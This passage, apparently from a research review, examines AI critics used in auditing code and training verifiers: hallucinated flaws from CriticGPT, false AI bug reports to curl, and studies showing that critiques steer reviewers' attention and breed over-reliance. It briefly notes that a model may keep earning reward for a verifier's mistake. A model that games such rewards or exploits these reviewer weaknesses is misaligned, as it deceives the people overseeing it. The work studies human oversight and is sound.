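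The reward model helps keep out invented flaws, but only those it has learned to recognise. An invented flaw that would have fooled the contractors can also get through the search.

Even with the search, CriticGPT wrote far more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote more than people alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams also made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues say the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs is still quite high in absolute terms. They don't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

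### What false flags cost an audit

Trębacz and colleagues use a formula that weighs the time a correct comment saves against the time lost to checking and false alarms. They apply it to a single comment, but it also works for an entire audit. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 programs, of which 20 are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones. The critic raises 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so its precision is only 14%.

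Suppose that each flaw found saves 60 minutes of later work, each flag takes 5 minutes to check, and each false alarm wastes another 5. The critic saves 960 minutes, but the auditors spend 570 minutes checking flags and lose 490 to false alarms, for a net loss of 100 minutes. To break even, the critic would need a precision of (5 + 5) / (60 + 5), or about 15%.

The precision is low mainly because so many of the programs are sound and can be flagged by mistake. If 200 of the 1,000 programs were flawed, the same critic would raise 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, a precision of 67%. A critic can therefore look good on a test set made up mostly of faulty programs but waste people's time in an audit where flaws are rare.

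The result also depends heavily on how much harm a missed flaw does. The table compares this critic with a more cautious one that finds half of the flaws and flags 2% of sound programs.

| | Thorough critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Sound programs flagged, out of 980 | 98 | about 20 |
| Precision | 14% | 33% |
| Net saving if finding a flaw saves 1 hour | −1.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
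| Net saving if finding a flaw saves 10 hours | 142 hours | 96 hours |

The thorough critic becomes the better choice once finding a flaw is worth more than about two and a quarter hours. If finding a flaw is worth ten hours, even a critic with 2% precision would break even. Finding a flaw in a verifier that supplies a training reward could be worth much more than that, since the model may keep earning rewards for the same mistake. But it could also be worth little. The leaky test suite that Zhang studied did almost no measurable damage.

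The audit does worse with Dong's figures for eight readings. At the same 2% rate of flawed programs, Dong's auditor would raise 6 correct flags and about 157 false ones, a precision of under 4%. Checking the flags would be worthwhile only if each flaw found justified at least four and a half hours of work. If half of the accepted programs were flawed, as KernelAudit found for some GPU kernels, about 65% of the same auditor's flags would be correct.

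Trębacz and colleagues favour precision in the reviewer that OpenAI gives to developers, partly because people may stop using a noisy tool. A deployed reviewer also often works from an incomplete specification, and many of its false alarms come from misreading the developer's intentions. Even a correct comment can do more harm than good if it is about, say, a typo in a private notebook. An automated check used in training can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what the developer wanted. For training, Trębacz and colleagues put catching mistakes first and accept an over-sensitive check. They warn that using the same verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

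In an audit of a training verifier, missed flaws can do as much harm as they do in training, but people have to read the false alarms. The best remedy is to make comments quicker to check. If every comment came with a test that settled it in one minute, and a false alarm wasted only one more minute, the thorough critic in the table would save about 12.5 hours even at one hour per flaw, compared with about 9 for the cautious critic.

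The formula assumes that auditors always recognize a false flag when they check it. If they accepted one in ten of the thorough critic's 98 false flags, they would report about 26 flawed programs when there were only 20. An audit meant to estimate the verifier's error rate could then overestimate it, even though the auditors had missed four real flaws.

### False reports to open-source maintainers

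Open-source maintainers have already had to check AI-written bug reports on a large scale. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, debunks a fabricated report in the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report describes a crash that does not happen, attributes it to a function that does not exist, and offers a made-up debugger session as proof.

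Reports like this became so common during 2025 and early 2026 that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on February 1, 2026. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that by then fewer than 5% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the confirmed share had risen to 15–16% by April, at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that made-up reports had almost disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

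Better models are probably part of the reason. Stenberg notes that reports now often include a small program that reproduces the problem, which used to be hard for reporters to write. But curl had also just removed the reward that encouraged junk reports, so the change can't be credited to the models alone.

Other projects report mixed experiences. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend as curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey, which found that low-quality AI material affected large projects most and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

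Better reports have not reduced curl's workload. Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in May as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, more than one a day. Each takes hours to days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides, and the better ones take longer. A real bug with an exaggerated description needs more thought than a fabricated crash, which is easy to dismiss once someone fails to reproduce it.

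A batch from November 2026 shows how common exaggeration has become. Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers made of them:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labelled problems as vulnerabilities far too readily, though he notes that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. An auditor also has to decide what counts as a flaw. In this batch, counting every real bug would have produced eight times as many flaws as counting only vulnerabilities.

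Finding possible flaws now costs very little compared with assessing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, calls deciding which issues are real the new bottleneck. The curl project responded by handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

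Some companies now filter AI findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In Agarwal's filter, AI agents tried to disprove each suspected flaw and rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The share of reports that maintainers confirm can therefore be much higher than the share of the model's original findings that are real. An auditor who reads a critic's unfiltered output should expect more false alarms than in curl's recent figures.

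Filtering can also remove real flaws. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected one candidate that a person later revived and that proved to be a real vulnerability.

Everyday code review tools are also still noisy. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) measured the share of useful feedback from 13 AI reviewers, and 12 averaged below 60%. The analysis included 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, which may well be worse than typical pull requests.

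### Errors that end up in the labels

A false alarm wastes an auditor's time, and if the auditor accepts it, it can become a wrong label in the training data. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make training worse if they are consistent across the labels.

Hallucinated flaws, like the errors of a weak test suite, do not average out. Suppose ten labellers use the same critic, and it flags every function that opens a file only for reading, as CriticGPT did with the "/safedir" answer. If the labellers accept that criticism even some of the time, read-only functions will score lower on average. Training would then push the model towards functions that can also write to files, which is less secure for this task.

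In Dong's tests on scientific code, an AI auditor repeatedly made the same mistake. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, in some cases because a single step did not solve the entire problem. Rewriting the instructions around the step lowered this to 36.0%, but also lowered recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. If someone had used the first set of flags as labels, more than two thirds of the correct programs would have been labeled as flawed.

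Other biases are harder to trace to the instructions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code, possibly because it looks less natural to them than model-written code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this worse and also lead models to justify wrong decisions persuasively.

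Asking more models for their opinion does not reliably expose a shared mistake. In one of Agarwal's projects, more than 80 AI agents working on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, endorsed a supposed weakness that would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to malformed ones. All ten agents assigned to review the claim confirmed it. A fresh agent then compiled and tested the library and found that the weakness did not exist.

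McAleese and colleagues also show how much a critique can change a label. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first labeller had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. The figure was 6% when a second person rated answers already rated flawless without seeing critiques. Part of the gap is expected because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The rest could come from real flaws that people miss on their own, or from sound answers that they marked down because the critique was convincing. Most of these answers were not code, so running tests could not have shown which explanation was right.

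## How a critique changes where reviewers look

A critique can weaken an audit even if every comment in it is true. Suppose a critic's only comment on the "/safedir" function is that the `startswith` check lets through a folder called "/safedir_other". The auditor creates the folder, confirms the flaw, records it and opens the next program. The auditor never thinks about the `abspath` line above the check, and so misses the symbolic-link flaw that comes from it.

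A critique steers attention when it changes which parts of an item a person examines. Believing a wrong comment is a separate problem, and it can happen even when the person is looking at the right line. Testing whether a comment is true protects the auditor from false comments, but it doesn't help them find errors on lines without comments. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a similar distinction in radiology, between cancers that readers never notice and cancers that they notice but dismiss.

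Steering does little harm in the example, because the auditor still marks the program as flawed. It would do more harm if the critic's only comment were the one about error messages. The auditor might spend ten minutes deciding that the comment doesn't matter, then pass a program with two security flaws.

### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how a model-written review changes the review a person then writes. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and planted 48 issues in six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines of code. The issues included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. In a number converter, for instance, the code for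 hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one, they started from nothing. In another, they started from a GPT-4 review and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically.

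| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
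| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. (The averages in the table give 81%, presumably because the 89% is an average of each reviewer's own percentage.) Their final reviews were longer than the unaided ones, but much of the extra material was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues from unaided reviewers 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 1.6. GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal bug.

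GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet the people who started from those reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as people who started without one. If the people given a review had kept the 42% and found half of the rest, they would have reached 71%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the result partly to GPT-4's omissions and partly to bias from its reviews, because the people who used them added barely any planted issues of their own.

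Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 listed mostly the issues that people find easily, and reviewers would have missed most of the remaining ones anyway because they were hard. One could test this by comparing how often assisted and unaided reviewers found the issues that GPT-4 missed, but Tufano and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Each review's comments covered roughly the same number of lines in all three conditions, but unaided reviewers differed more from one another in which lines they commented on. On the Java version of the number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's help raised three such issues. If a company has several people audit the same program so that each can catch what the others miss, giving them all the same critique could undo some of the benefit.

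Reviewers given the complete review also covered only 407 distinct lines, 16% fewer than the unaided reviewers. All of its comments were true and about real issues, so even an accurate critique can apparently steer where people look. The review did no harm here because it included all the planted issues, but the reviewers had no way of knowing that.

Some of the narrowing is automatic, however, because two people who keep the same supplied comment have both commented on the same line, wherever else they looked. The researchers also recorded which lines people commented on, not which lines they read, so a reviewer who studied the whole program and found nothing to add would look the same in these figures as one who stopped after the last supplied comment.

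Reviewers who had the supplied reviews were no more confident and took longer on average, though the difference in time could be chance. Even with the complete review, they had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

### How far the result carries

With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect. In the paper's statistical model, the estimated odds of finding a planted issue were nearly identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may be too small and ask others to replicate it.

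The programs were also short enough to read in full. In a large project, where nobody reads everything, a critique might have more influence over what people read. Most of the planted issues concerned how easy the code is to maintain, whereas an auditor of a verifier usually needs to know whether the code gives the right result.

The 89% is unlikely to hold in ordinary work. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers in real projects changed their code after 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, and after 60% of valid human ones. Keeping a comment in an experiment takes a reviewer no effort, whereas a developer who acts on one has to write the fix. Developers in the study were also more likely to act on AI comments attached to a particular piece of code than on comments about a whole file or pull request. CriticGPT attaches its comments to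 quoted code, so they may get more attention than the low rates would lead one to expect.

The experiment used the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, which is now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a recent model. A better critic leaves fewer flaws for an auditor to overlook, but auditors may also search less once they learn that it is usually right. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited a controlled study with these results as evidence that model-written reviews redirect attention.

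*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports related evidence from a larger randomized trial at Meta, which tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to address it. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. When Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, the slowdown disappeared. The trial measured review time rather than missed bugs, but a reviewer checking a patch could have spent that time on the rest of the code.

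### When a comment works as a reminder

An earlier experiment gives a more favourable picture of how comments affect attention. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a short piece of Java code with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the other matching bug but make them miss the unrelated one.

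The task had two versions. In one, the comment was about a function that fails if its input is null (empty), which reviewers do not usually check for. In the other, it was about a corner case, an unusual situation that the code handles wrongly, which they usually do check for.

| Subject of the comment | Bug to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null input | The other null-input bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
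| Null input | The unrelated bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | The other corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | The unrelated bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant, and it is very large. The comment about null input led people to look for something they would otherwise have ignored. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders, and that they have no evidence for hiding one reviewer's comments from the next. Similarly, a critic that points out one unsafe path check could prompt an auditor to look for others elsewhere in the program.

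The evidence that the comments did no harm is weaker. In both versions, people who saw the comment found the unrelated bug less often. Across the two versions combined, 63% found it with a comment and 71% without, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that even a much larger sample with the same proportions would show only a trivial effect. But a fall from 82% to 67%, if real, would matter a lot to an auditor trying to count flaws. Some participants who saw the corner-case comment also said they concentrated on corner cases and did not consider null values.

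The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why narrowing appeared in only one of them. Spadini and colleagues showed people one comment by a human colleague, which was clearly not a finished review, and asked them to continue the review and find as many bugs as possible. The developers who received GPT-4's text started with nearly nine issues, already written up as a review they could hand in. It seems plausible that one comment prompts people to search while a long list replaces their search, but neither experiment tested this by varying the number of comments.

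The two studies also measured different things. Spadini and colleagues counted the reviewers who found a particular bug, while Tufano and colleagues counted the lines that reviewers commented on. A group of reviewers could comment on fewer lines and still find as many serious bugs.

### Uneven attention in unaided review

Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly when they work alone. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, and files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

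They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, who reviewed five short files. The first and last files each had a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One bug was in a function that calculates discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checks for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get nothing. When this file came first, 61% of participants found the bug, compared with 36% when it came last. For the other bug, a missing `break` statement, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

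Unaided review is an imperfect standard for judging a critique. A critic that comments on the last file might send an auditor to code they would otherwise have skimmed. People are also poor judges of these effects. About three quarters of the participants thought the file's position had not affected whether they found the bug. If an auditor says they read the whole program as usual before considering the critique, that is weak evidence that they did.

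A label alone can change what reviewers look for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code labelled as the work of a language model. Reviewers with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors and looked more for quality and consistency problems. Those with less trust concentrated on whether the logic was correct. The overall review process stayed similar. An auditor of AI output always knows that a model wrote it, so they bring such expectations to the work before they see any critique.

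### What contractors did with CriticGPT's comments

McAleese and colleagues found that when contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, they often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

The deletions show that contractors did not accept everything the critic wrote. They added few new comments, which could mean that the critique steered them, but this could also happen without steering. For example, a contractor working alone might have found two flaws, both of which are among the critic's four comments. With the critique, they could read every line with the usual care, keep those two comments, delete a nitpick, perhaps keep a comment about a flaw they would have missed, and still add nothing.

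This explanation is quite likely, since CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding planted bugs and the contractors may not have had much to add. Effort could also play a part, since deleting a comment takes less time and thought than writing a new one.

Separating these explanations would have required OpenAI to compare the two groups only on flaws the critic had missed. If unaided contractors found 40% of those and assisted contractors found 20%, the critique would have halved the assisted group's chance of finding them. If both groups found 40%, the lack of new comments would be harmless. Researchers in breast cancer screening have made this comparison.

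### Cancers that the software did not mark

For decades, software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and a radiologist then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Like a critic's comments, each mark refers to a specific place. Later tests can show which patients had cancer, so researchers know which cancers the software failed to mark.

The marks can help people even if the software misses many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 experiment, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms. Of these, 31 came from women whose screening had appeared normal but who developed cancer before the next round, so these cases resemble a verifier's false accepts. The software marked 16 of the 31 cancers. Radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the marks and 42.1% with them. But with the marks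 they also recalled more women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

Results in everyday use were less encouraging. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found that such software did not improve radiologists' performance.

Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading mammograms with and without a modern AI system that scores suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that, for one woman without cancer, one radiologist's gaze covered 12.3% of the breast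 without the AI and 9.2% with it.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair if the software marks the right areas. But Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, write that readers miss more cancers when the software fails, and that marks drawn on the image may make this worse because they capture attention.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the loss directly. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with AI six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

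Software that causes a loss of that size can still help readers find more cancers overall. Suppose readers find 71% of all cancers unaided, and with the software they confirm every cancer it marks but find only 39% of the others. They would find more cancers with the software if it marked more than about 52% of all cancers. However, nearly all the cancers they missed would be ones the software had also missed.

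The figures warrant caution for several reasons. All ten readers worked without the AI first, so the change may partly reflect the order. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Readers also correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without the AI. If false marks had simply misled readers, this figure should have fallen. Readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the improvement on healthy patients.

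Reading an X-ray is also much faster than reviewing a program. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. CriticGPT's contractors had far more time to look beyond the critic's comments, and nobody knows whether their loss in detecting unmarked flaws would be nearly as large.

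Steering also probably does not account for the whole loss among the mammogram readers. On the cancers that the AI had missed, Taib and colleagues found that readers' eyes paused on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small change next to a fall from 71% to 39%. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

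## When reviewers accept a wrong critique

Suppose someone has fixed the "/safedir" function, but the critic still objects that it opens files only for reading. An auditor who would have passed the function without the critique now marks it as flawed. This is over-reliance, where the auditor does worse with a wrong critique than with none. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct critique. For example, an auditor of the original function might read that the `startswith` check lets in "/safedir_other", wrongly assume that `abspath` already handles such paths, and dismiss the comment.

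### Why average accuracy hides both mistakes

The strictest way to measure these mistakes is to have people record a verdict before they see the AI's advice and another one afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind. Applied to critiques, it looks like this:

| First verdict | Critique | Final verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
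| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the critique |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

In most audits, people see the critique from the start, so they give no earlier verdict to compare with their final one. Researchers instead take the items on which the AI was wrong and compare people who saw its critique with people who didn't. This measures the harm to the group but doesn't identify which individuals the critique misled.

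How often people follow an AI doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They get everything right if they overrule it only when it is wrong, but on yes-or-no questions they get just a third right if they overrule it only when it is right. People's accuracy doesn't show how well they judge the AI's advice either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can score well by accepting everything from an accurate system, without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

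Overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at the most important part of their job. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, they correctly cleared 326 of the 379 healthy cases, up from 255 without it, but found only 284 of the 379 cancers, down from 307. Their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed.

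### A fact-checker shown piece by piece

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. They asked paid online raters to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence.

The AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

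The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because a company could leave the rest to the AI.

One group of raters worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection of the AI's output. The paper's example is the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes would learn that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and would have to draw the conclusion themselves. Raters who saw everything would also read the AI's conclusion, with a verdict of "Accurate".

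| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

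The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. One caption in the paper lists unaided accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

Quotes were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Reasoning with verdicts helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score, without reasoning, also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Those who saw only the verdict did worse too, but that drop could have been chance.

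These results depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right on 90% of the items and people responded to each kind of help as they did here, average accuracy would be about 70% with no help, 78% with quotes and 82% with reasoning and verdicts. A company looking only at the average would show its raters everything, but those raters would misjudge about 55% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 36% for raters who saw only quotes. If the point of an audit is to find an automated system's mistakes, accuracy on those items matters more than the average.

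Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. The interface warned raters that the AI could be wrong, and every kind of help made them slower. Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus, equal to the hourly wage, for getting at least 80% of ratings right. With the bonus, unaided raters got 67.1% right on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

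In a later wave of experiments, many raters had practised the task, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those working alone. One likely reason is that skilled raters already get more sentences right, which leaves fewer errors for the assistant to correct and more right answers that it could lead them to change.

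Practice may also have contributed to the paper's best result. When the AI labelled the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided raters settled the other 280, accuracy on the full set was 89.3%. With raters who saw quotes, it was 91.3%. The researchers acknowledge that some of this improvement may have come from practice, because they opened the second experiment to people who had taken part before.

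### From checking facts to checking code and proofs

A comment on code usually combines the parts that this experiment separated. CriticGPT's comment on the "/safedir" answer, for example, gives an auditor the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict together, the same combination that misled the fact-checkers.

The evidence is different, though. A web page exists independently of the AI that quotes it. A quoted line of code shows the auditor where to look, but it can't confirm the critic's claim about it. A program that tries to open a file in "/safedir_other" is closer to a web source, and in one way better, because the auditor can run it and see the result. It can still mislead the auditor if it tests for something the task never required.

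How easily an auditor can check a critique of a mathematical proof depends on the objection. If the critic claims that a step divides by zero when x = 3, the auditor can substitute 3 and check. If it claims that the proof swaps a limit and an integral without justification, the auditor needs to know which theorem would allow the swap and whether its conditions hold. A persuasive explanation probably has more influence in the second case, because the auditor has no quick way to test it.

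A critic can be wrong in two ways, which Jain and colleagues do not report separately. It can invent a flaw, as when the fact-checker wrongly calls a sentence inaccurate, or miss one, as when it wrongly calls a sentence accurate. The earlier experiments with CriticGPT and with summaries suggest that people resist invented flaws at least some of the time, but provide little evidence about what people do when a critic misses a flaw.

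Auditors of code also tend to be more expert than online raters and to spend much longer on each item. Expertise reduces the harm from wrong suggestions but may not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops probably overstate the harm because they aren't measured from unaided accuracy. The researchers also built up trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, before making 12 of the next 40 wrong.

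### Auditors who left the AI's draft unchanged

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied people using AI to audit another AI system. They asked 71 students from one university course to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested attacks, another (the Detector) flagged failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the audit report.

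With the agents, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But an attack counted as a success if the student concluded it had worked, and nobody independently checked the chatbot's replies. A language model extracted the students' conclusions from their written reflections and final reports. Students who had the agents submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited, and the drafting agent had based those reports on the Detector's verdict. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the agents' judgment more than the students'.

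Even the attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition, compared with 4.4% when they worked alone. The students may have learned better tactics from the suggestions, or they may have become more willing to call a reply a failure because the Detector had flagged it.

The Detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same type of failure for 264 of those and the same severity for 222. They rated 43% of exchanges high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when working alone. One student wrote of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

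This level of agreement suggests over-reliance, but the study can't establish that because nobody determined which flags were correct. Students who agree with a correct flag are relying on the AI appropriately. The figures also seem somewhat inconsistent. Only 51 assisted attacks counted as successes, so at least 224 of the flagged exchanges were not recorded as successful attacks. Students may have accepted the Detector's label for the type of problem without accepting that the chatbot had failed.

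### What developers report

Developers who use AI reviewers every day describe both mistakes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that make no sense on closer inspection, but "superficially it might make sense and people go ahead and change the code", which then introduces problems.

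Other answers point to under-reliance. In the survey, 45% said that at least half the time, the code's author did not engage with the AI's comments. One developer said the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people learned to ignore it. People may therefore keep ignoring a reviewer that once produced many false alarms, even after its developers improve it.

Still, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made their reviews worse. These are opinions, and people who accept a wrong comment usually don't know it. Newman and colleagues collected strategies that developers found helpful for other common problems with AI review, such as imprecise or long-winded comments, but found none for over-reliance.

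Reliance may also grow with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The paper interprets this as habituation, but reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The study concerns AI-written code, not critiques, but an auditor who reads hundreds of mostly correct critiques could also begin to accept them more often and check them less carefully.

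### When the critique reports nothing

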